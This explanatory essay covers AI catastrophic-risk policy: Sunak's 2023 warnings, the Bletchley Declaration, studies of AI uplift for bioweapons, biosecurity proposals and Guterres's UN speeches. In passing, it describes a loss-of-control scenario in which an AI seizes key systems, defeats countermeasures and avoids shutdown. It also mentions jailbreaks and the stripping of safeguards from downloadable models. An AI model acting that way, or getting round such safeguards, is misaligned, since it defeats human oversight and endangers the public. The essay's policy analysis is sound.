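Officials expected digital harms, such as hacking, fraud and images of child abuse, to be both the most likely and the most damaging by 2025. They thought AI was more likely to amplify existing dangers than to create new ones. It might help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment, planning and even weapons development, but officials judged that the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. Building a weapon requires components, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing the work. Officials added that these barriers had been falling and that AI could make them fall faster.

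The first danger Sunak listed was the weapons his officials thought hardest to build, and the third was the crimes they thought most likely. He may have ranked the dangers by severity, which would be reasonable, but he did not say so. He also did not mention the difficulty of obtaining physical supplies.

The main discussion paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, is even more cautious about biology. It describes the effect of existing systems on biological and chemical security as "still limited". Officials could not tell whether AI offered more than a web search, because studies had not yet compared the two when Sunak gave his warning. Researchers have since tried to measure the difference.

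Sunak's account of loss of control is much closer to the papers. Officials called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others thought it was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. The Government Office for Science, which consulted more than 50 experts for its paper on future risks, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat but reported that many experts considered one "highly unlikely". To pose such a threat, an AI would have to gain control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, then defeat people's countermeasures and avoid being switched off.

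The Government Office for Science used "highly unlikely" to summarise what outside experts had told it, and elsewhere in the same paper it described their view as "very low likelihood". The phrase therefore does not show that the experts saw a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe, as it would on the intelligence scale, which applies to the assessment to 2025.

Sunak linked loss of control only to superintelligence, but his officials also described a slower route that doesn't require AI to seek power. People would hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until taking control back became too difficult.

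The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, intelligence services discover that terrorist groups are trying to develop biological weapons with freely available AI. In another, AI disappoints its investors and most people feel indifferent to it. The office said that the scenarios were not predictions, and that it had left out largely benign futures because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult ones.

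### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Before it opened, James Phillips wrote in the Spectator that governments had not agreed whether AI was a big risk, let alone whether to regulate it. Sunak had modelled his AI taskforce on the covid-19 vaccine taskforce, but Phillips said that everyone had known what the vaccine taskforce was for.

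In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries at the summit agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The phrase "deliberate or unintentional" covers both misuse and loss of control. The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it does not estimate how likely catastrophic harm is.

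Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the summit's declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, had urged him to withdraw China's invitation because of how the Chinese state used technology against its own people. Kissinger and Allison counted the United States and China as the two AI superpowers, so without China only one of them would have signed.

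The Bletchley Declaration acknowledges that AI could cause terrible harm but commits its signatories to little. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, while recognising that their approaches might differ. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but do not require it. The Declaration is still useful because later speakers can point to a text signed by both the United States and China that uses the word "catastrophic".

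The next day, a smaller group discussed how governments and developers could work together on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, not including China, along with the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### The institute and the scientific report

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in the run-up to the summit, building on a taskforce that had already received £100 million. Sunak said it would test new types of AI for everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". The institute outlasted his government and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

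AISI addressed Sunak's concern that only the companies were checking their own models, but he had proposed no law to make them cooperate. He said they had "trusted the UK with privileged access", which they could withdraw more easily than they could ignore a legal duty. Peter Kyle, then the Labour opposition's science spokesman, said he had yet to see concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models.

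Sunak's proposal for an expert panel also advanced at the summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report, which became the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The report had 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel that included representatives of 30 countries. There is also a 2026 edition.

Matthew Gill and Paul Shepley of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, accepted in *Government* (2023) that strict British rules on developing AI would achieve little if developers could move elsewhere. At best, such rules would give the government time to negotiate international rules or prepare its own population, and they would be useful only if it did so. Gill and Shepley thought ministers were doing too little about retraining, misinformation and the protection of energy and financial systems. Their complaint is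 sensible, since Sunak said almost nothing in his speech about the jobs people might lose, despite saying a good deal about those AI would create.

### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Others thought the emphasis on extreme dangers was harmful. At a Royal Society event the day before Sunak spoke, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI complained of attention to "a small basket of speculative risks" at the expense of everyday ones. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher, said the summit would not discuss who would profit from AI and who would control it. After the speech, Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect objected that the summit excluded unions although AI was already changing workplaces. Earlier in the year, an editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes and disputes, had urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

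Sunak's officials agreed with part of this, writing that it would be inefficient to focus on unpredictable future risks while neglecting clear present ones. They also thought that reducing today's harms was good preparation for some later ones, so a government need not always choose between the two. The summit included sessions on elections, bias, crime and online safety, though its main subjects were misuse and loss of control.

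Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, tried to bring the two sets of concerns together. Speaking in London on 1 November, she named cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons devised with AI that could endanger millions of lives. She said people called such threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures, and a young father in prison because facial recognition misidentified him. She asked whether these harms were existential too for the people concerned.

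Harris used the word "existential" to make a moral point, that harm to one person can be total for that person. That usage does not help in judging whether AI could end humanity. Even her biological example was catastrophic rather than existential in the strict sense. Her conclusion does not depend on the word, however. A government can act against both wrongful imprisonment and biological weapons if it has the staff and money.

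The objection rests on a claim of cause and effect, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of it. They wanted to know whether people who read about existential risk become less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all:

- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May
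- 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

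The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating also rose, by 0.18 points. In the third, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

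In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the p-value (roughly, how often chance alone would produce so large a difference) was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. That makes a real effect doubtful, but only the second experiment included British participants, so the evidence is weakest for the public Sunak was addressing.

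Hoes and Gilardi report no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the study's title makes. They recruited through an online panel and balanced their samples for ideology and gender, but that does not make the samples representative of either country. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news.

A bigger limitation is that Brooks and Neff were complaining about governments' agendas, which a survey of the public cannot measure. Ministers could neglect bias in hiring software even while voters remained worried about it.

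Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, give a different reason to doubt that talk of extinction takes over public debate. They argue that it has failed to mobilise people for long, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily picture themselves in the scenario. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits the Zurich ratings and suggests that Sunak's quotation did more to produce headlines than to change what voters worried about.

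### Sunak's answers to the five questions

1. **Harm:** attacks with chemical or biological weapons, terrorism, cybercrime and, at the extreme, human extinction.
2. **Route:** mostly misuse, with loss of control as a separate and more remote danger.
3. **Likelihood:** "most unlikely" for loss of control. He gave none for the weapons, although his officials had judged the physical obstacles almost certain to remain until 2025.
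4. **Evidence:** three government papers, which anyone can read apart from the intelligence behind one of them, and the warnings of AI developers, who have a commercial interest in the subject.
5. **Action:** government testing, an international statement and a scientific panel, all of which he got within days, but no new legal duties for the companies.

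## What research shows about AI and man-made pandemics

Rishi Sunak, Kissinger and Allison, Kamala Harris and the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* all linked AI to biological weapons or engineered pandemics, and Donald Trump has proposed using AI to verify the ban on such weapons. When Sunak spoke in 2023, little research had tested the claim. Researchers have since compared AI models with virologists, tested beginners in a laboratory with and without AI, and asked forecasters how likely a man-made epidemic is. AI models now answer questions about failed virology experiments better than most specialists, but it is much less clear that they enable an untrained person to carry out virology experiments.

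### What an attacker would need

Someone who wanted to start an epidemic on purpose would need four things:

- **Knowledge** of which methods exist, which steps come first and why a step has failed.
- **Hands-on skill**, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination.
- **Materials**, including biological supplies, equipment and a laboratory.
- **Delivery**, meaning a way of exposing people to the disease.

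An attacker needs knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and a means of delivery, so a model could remove one obstacle completely and still leave most people unable to carry out an attack. A chatbot could help most with knowledge. It could also coach someone through laboratory work, though it can't do the work for them. It might help someone plan how to obtain materials, but a supplier still has to sell them. There is little public research on delivery, for good reason, so almost all the evidence concerns knowledge and skill.

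Early research was thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, considered the dangers from chatbots that help people find information and make plans, and from specialised biological tools that help them create something new. It described the studies of both as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and openness. Several larger experiments have followed, mostly on general-purpose models.

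### The virology test

SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) measures how well a model can work out what went wrong in a complicated virology experiment. Expert virologists with internet access got an average of 22.1% right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, got 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialities.

Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives Mythos 5.1 58%. Two slightly older Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, scored 59% and 55%. An earlier version of the test ranked Opus 5 above Mythos 5, so gaps of a few points mean little. All three models scored far higher than the human experts.

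These scores are strong evidence about knowledge, but Mythos 5.1 still got about two in five questions wrong. A beginner would probably act on a bad answer that a virologist might notice. Experts also wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner whose cells have died may not know what to ask.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the researchers work for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology.

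The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. Those assessing the results did not know which participants had used AI.

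The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI held anyone back.

AI seemed to help more with some tasks than with others. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and it was significant. That comparison is less reliable, because leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the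 step.

The models gave their worst advice on assembling DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. As the weeks passed, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

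### Why the trial leaves the danger open

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that someone with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without it. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, a range that runs from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

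For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by those limits gives a range from about 4.5%, which a government could reasonably ignore, to about 15%, which it could not.

The range is so wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore can't show that AI makes no difference, but its results indicate that a very large effect, such as a tenfold one, is unlikely for these models and users.

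The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. It was harder in other ways, since an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with others or become more skilled at using AI than the participants were. In the AI group, 40% never showed a model a photograph of their work. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so extra practice with chatbots might not have made much difference.

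Five beginners also completed the core tasks without AI. Practical skill is evidently a high barrier, but some people can overcome it in two months if given a laboratory and supplies. This makes control over materials more important, whatever AI can do.

The biggest reason for caution about these results is the age of the models. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 only in August. No one appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

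### Better results at the keyboard than at the bench

Other experiments with people suggest that the setting matters a great deal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, including these:

| Year | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Played attackers, with AI and the web or the web alone | No significant uplift |
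| 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial by Anthropic | No significant uplift |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work, in a trial by Anthropic | No evidence of uplift |
| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory work | AI group did better, but too few people to tell |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | No significant difference on the main measure |

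The 57 novices used models including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all three of which were also available in the laboratory trial. With much the same models, then, novices showed a fourfold improvement on computer tasks and no clear improvement in the laboratory. The type of work probably explains the difference, although the two trials also measured success differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also cites research showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The laboratory trial suggests that most beginners need more than accurate guidance to succeed.

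Automation could reduce the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One of OpenAI's smaller models also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Trials in which participants do the lab work by hand may therefore underestimate what AI will let people with such robots do. These people would still need access to a robot and the right supplies, so the companies that run automated laboratories are a sensible place for checks.

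### What the developers conclude about their own models

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It first used the rating in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent, as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards two months earlier because it could not rule out that the model gave users dangerous help.

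Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon that might cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

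In September 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. In the summary of the same document, the company judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but it is less definite in the detailed chapter. There it writes that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having those capabilities, that certainty is difficult, and that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross the threshold. A politician who says Anthropic has proved that AI can help beginners make weapons would be overstating the case. The company has decided to act as though that were true, which is sensible when a mistake could kill many people.

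Its reasons for the CB-2 decision come mostly from people who worked with the model. Experts scored the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a world leader in the field could offer. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, and one chemist gave it a 0. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also overstated how well its plans would work until someone challenged it. People who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch the mistakes, while others carried them forward. The same problem may be part of what went wrong for the beginners in the laboratory.

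Another exercise is more worrying. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had experts in plant disease and three did not. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the teams with experts, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. The task itself was harmless. Because all the biologists were highly trained, the exercise bears more on the danger from professionals than from beginners.

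Anthropic had found the decision harder in June. In *Claude Fable 5*, its document on the previous generation, it called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can be this dangerous and still fall short of the CB-2 threshold, because it can make a capable team faster without replacing its best scientist.

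*Review of the CB risk determination*, published by outside reviewers on the forum LessWrong, mostly accepts Anthropic's September decision and agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but it objects to how Anthropic decided. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although it had outsiders test the model for other dangers. Sunak objected in 2023 to companies marking their own homework, and the public still depends on Anthropic's own assessment of these risks.

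### The forecast of 0.3% and 1.5% a year

Laboratory trials don't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. To estimate the overall risk, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with good track records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

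*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk of a man-made pandemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025, according to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

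Such percentages look small because they cover a single year. If the risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of avoiding such an epidemic for ten years is 0.997 to the power of ten, or about 97%, which leaves a 3% chance of at least one. At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one is about 14%. The forecasters did not make these ten-year estimates, which assume that the risk stays constant. That assumption is doubtful because both AI and the defences against disease are changing.

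A later survey casts doubt on the conclusion that the risk rose to 1.5% a year once o3 met the condition. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people for the same institute after Active Site contacted it in August 2025, months after o3's result. They asked about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that caused either 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, and some in the second may not have known about o3. Even so, if experts believed that success on the VCT multiplied the risk by five, the later figure should have been higher. Perhaps the first group expected that a model able to pass the test would also be much more useful in a laboratory.

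Participants in the second survey also predicted the results of the Active Site trial before they saw them. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, well above the real figures of 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%, although the groups were small. After Parry and colleagues told participants the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

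However, the forecasters raised their median estimate of the risk to 0.7% when asked to imagine that a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. They expected success with AI to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% by 2030. Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on tests like the VCT, so these figures could easily be too low.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. "Human-caused" included accidents such as laboratory leaks, so even the 0.3% baseline isn't the chance of a deliberate attack, let alone one that used AI. Leaders who quote these figures should present them as informed guesses about a broad category of disaster.

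### What safeguards did to the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its first group to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus, an assumption far beyond anything the laboratory trial found. The median expert then put the annual risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to the original baseline, if two kinds of safeguard were in place:

1. Companies kept their most capable models private and protected them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.
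2. The law in major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

Over ten years at constant risk, that would reduce the chance of an epidemic from about 12% to about 4%. The second safeguard controls materials, so it works whether or not an attacker has used AI and would be worth having even if the sceptics are right about chatbots.

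Progress on the first has been mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, in tests that included biological requests. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and they cannot then recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, released in November, that is among the highest scorers on a text-only version of the VCT. Reflection AI ran a small trial, without a laboratory, and found no material uplift. It also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds, but this offers little protection if a determined person can modify the model.

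### From an epidemic to extinction

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation that advises on national security, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Its researchers found that this was possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. They thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction through nuclear war or climate change, and saw pandemics as a bigger threat.

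A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many of them presumably in isolated places. For humanity to go extinct, something would then have to stop the population from recovering. An attacker who used AI to start an epidemic would therefore be very unlikely to cause extinction, even with a disease far deadlier than any in history. Such an epidemic would still be catastrophic, so RAND's finding is no reason to neglect biosecurity.

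Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he sees pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns", more so than AI doom. According to ConsumerAffairs, he opposes shutting down AI research and favours better safety measures and planning.

### Raj Panjabi's proposals

Raj Panjabi thinks governments should decide in advance what would count as an emergency. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes a night in 2023 when he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread from person to person as the sign of a possible pandemic. They compared data from nearby emergency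 rooms with earlier years and found nothing unusual.

He wants the same discipline for AI. In his article of 9 October 2026 he names three warning signs and pairs each with a measure:

| Warning sign | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous sequence that AI has generated, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design systems carry watermarks and tracing tools |
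| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of desktop DNA synthesisers expand their screening |

Panjabi accepts that AI has not removed the physical barriers, and he sees this as a reason to strengthen them while they still work. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, warned in September that AI had crossed dangerous thresholds in 2026, including for biological attacks. Panjabi replies that no action followed because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen.

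His list concentrates on skill and materials, where the evidence suggests that most would-be attackers still fail. Under it, not every alarming chatbot answer counts as an emergency. Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases of biological misuse, including one in which a researcher was studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. The company banned the accounts. Panjabi argues that such a disclosure shows neither that weapons have become frighteningly easy to make nor that the safeguards are adequate, because it leaves out what AI could have helped the person do.

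But the comparison with Cambodia is imperfect. In 2023 the agreed sign would have led the government to spend billions of dollars on vaccines and treatments within days. Testing, tracing and screening are precautions that must be in place before a warning sign appears, or nobody might notice it. A government that adopted his list would also need to decide what to do next, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model.

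It would also need the power to do so. Panjabi complains that the White House accord lets companies decide what their safeguards are and when a risk is serious enough to act on. A DNA screening bill with support from both parties in the Senate had not moved since January.

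## António Guterres and the UN Security Council, 2023 to 2026

Panjabi objected that the White House accord lets companies judge for themselves when a risk is serious. António Guterres, whose second term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, has spent years asking governments to make that judgment together. He cannot force them to, so his requests need to be clear. They have become more precise, but not as quickly as his warnings about AI have become more alarming.

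### From disruption to "runaway" AI

In 2017 Guterres warned the General Assembly about upheaval more than catastrophe. He said AI had "spectacular" potential but could disrupt jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to the timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

The Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security, held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", while the main American worry was censorship and repression. Guterres expressed concern about how AI might interact with other fields, including biotechnology, three months before Rishi Sunak put chemical and biological weapons at the top of his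 list of dangers. But Guterres linked AI and biotechnology only loosely. AI could contribute to a biological disaster through a terrorist, a state weapons programme or a careless laboratory, and each would need different rules.

Guterres was more precise about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. He repeated his call to ban them in December 2024, at a Council meeting chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken (UN Geneva, 2024). Governments could at least vote on that request, because he specified what they should prohibit.

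South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the next debate, in September 2025. Guterres told the Council that AI was "no longer a distant horizon" and that people could use it responsibly to prevent harm, according to the UN's summary. He also said that the window for shaping it was closing. Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025) reports that he cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as proof that governments can agree on rules for dangerous technologies. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, while arms-control treaties limit what states may own, so anyone designing rules for AI would have to choose between these very different approaches or combine them.

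Guterres's language became stronger in 2026. In July he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, by saying that AI was advancing at "runaway speed". *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that he also described AI's deployment as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". On 16 September he told reporters that the world faced three existential threats: "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The quotation comes from *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

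In July, "runaway" described how fast companies were developing and deploying AI, a pace people could choose to slow. In September it described AI itself, which suggests that people might be unable to stop it.

### The farewell speech

Guterres organized his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, around four "tests of power": war and peace, the climate, AI and inequality. He said power was moving from governments to a few companies and individuals, and from humans to machines. "The danger is technology without accountability," he said, as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world and urges leaders to cooperate*.

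He asked for more than he had before. According to Slodkowski, he wanted:

- the leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards
- governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI"
- a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight".

Sharing information is the most practical of these requests, and Washington had already proposed a notification system to Beijing. Oversight is harder, because someone must decide who the overseers are and what they may inspect. "Responsible pacing" is the vaguest request, since it could mean training models more slowly, releasing them later, or waiting for the results of safety tests. Guterres asked governments only to advance the conditions for pacing, so a government could claim to have complied without slowing anything down.

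The idea already had support in the AI industry. Ten days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed him. Their support made Guterres's request look less eccentric but did not persuade Donald Trump, who rejected international control of AI within the hour.

The day before, Guterres had welcomed a more detailed proposal from 22 countries, led by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister. They declared that AI must remain under human control. Guterres highlighted their call to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds of capability, according to dpa-AFX. Agreeing thresholds in advance is close to what Panjabi recommends for biology. The declaration doesn't commit anyone to creating the institution,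 and not all its supporters want to slow down. Stubb told the Assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate.

### "Killer robots"

"Killer robots must have no place in our future," Guterres said in the same speech. Henry Hoffmann, a Chicago computer scientist, thought this made AI sound like science fiction. He complained that Guterres and Trump both pushed people "to pick a team" instead of considering real risks and possible remedies, Boston 25 News reported.

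Guterres can fairly reply that he was talking about weapons. "Killer robots" is a common nickname for the autonomous weapons he had wanted to ban since well before this speech, and his previous sentence was about never surrendering life-and-death decisions to machines. Kentaro Toyama, who teaches information technology at the University of Michigan, said that killer robots "are real" and that in August a Russian drone that seemed to be using AI had chosen a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also quotes the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warning of a "real possibility" that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield.

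The defence works for autonomous weapons but not for runaway AI. The two problems are different because a drone that picks its own target may be doing what its army wants, and then nobody has lost control of it. Someone who hears "killer robots" and "runaway AI" in one speech could easily imagine a single danger in which armed machines turn on their makers. Hoffmann is therefore right about the speech's probable effect, even though the phrase was accurate.

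The day after Guterres spoke, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also used such an image, comparing AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But on the day of Guterres's speech, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, ran under a headline about the UN's own AI panel warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

### The scientific panel

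The General Assembly created that body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by a resolution of 26 August 2025. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the Assembly appointed 40 members from 37 countries, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Another member, Qinghua Lu, specialises in AI engineering and safety.

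Panel members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. According to the United Nations, UN officials run the panel's secretariat, but the UN does not direct its scientific work or approve its findings. The panel therefore has some independence from both Guterres and member states. It must describe evidence without prescribing policy, so "responsible pacing" is Guterres's request, not a panel recommendation. It also covers only non-military AI, so its reports can support what he says about runaway AI but not what he says about killer robots.

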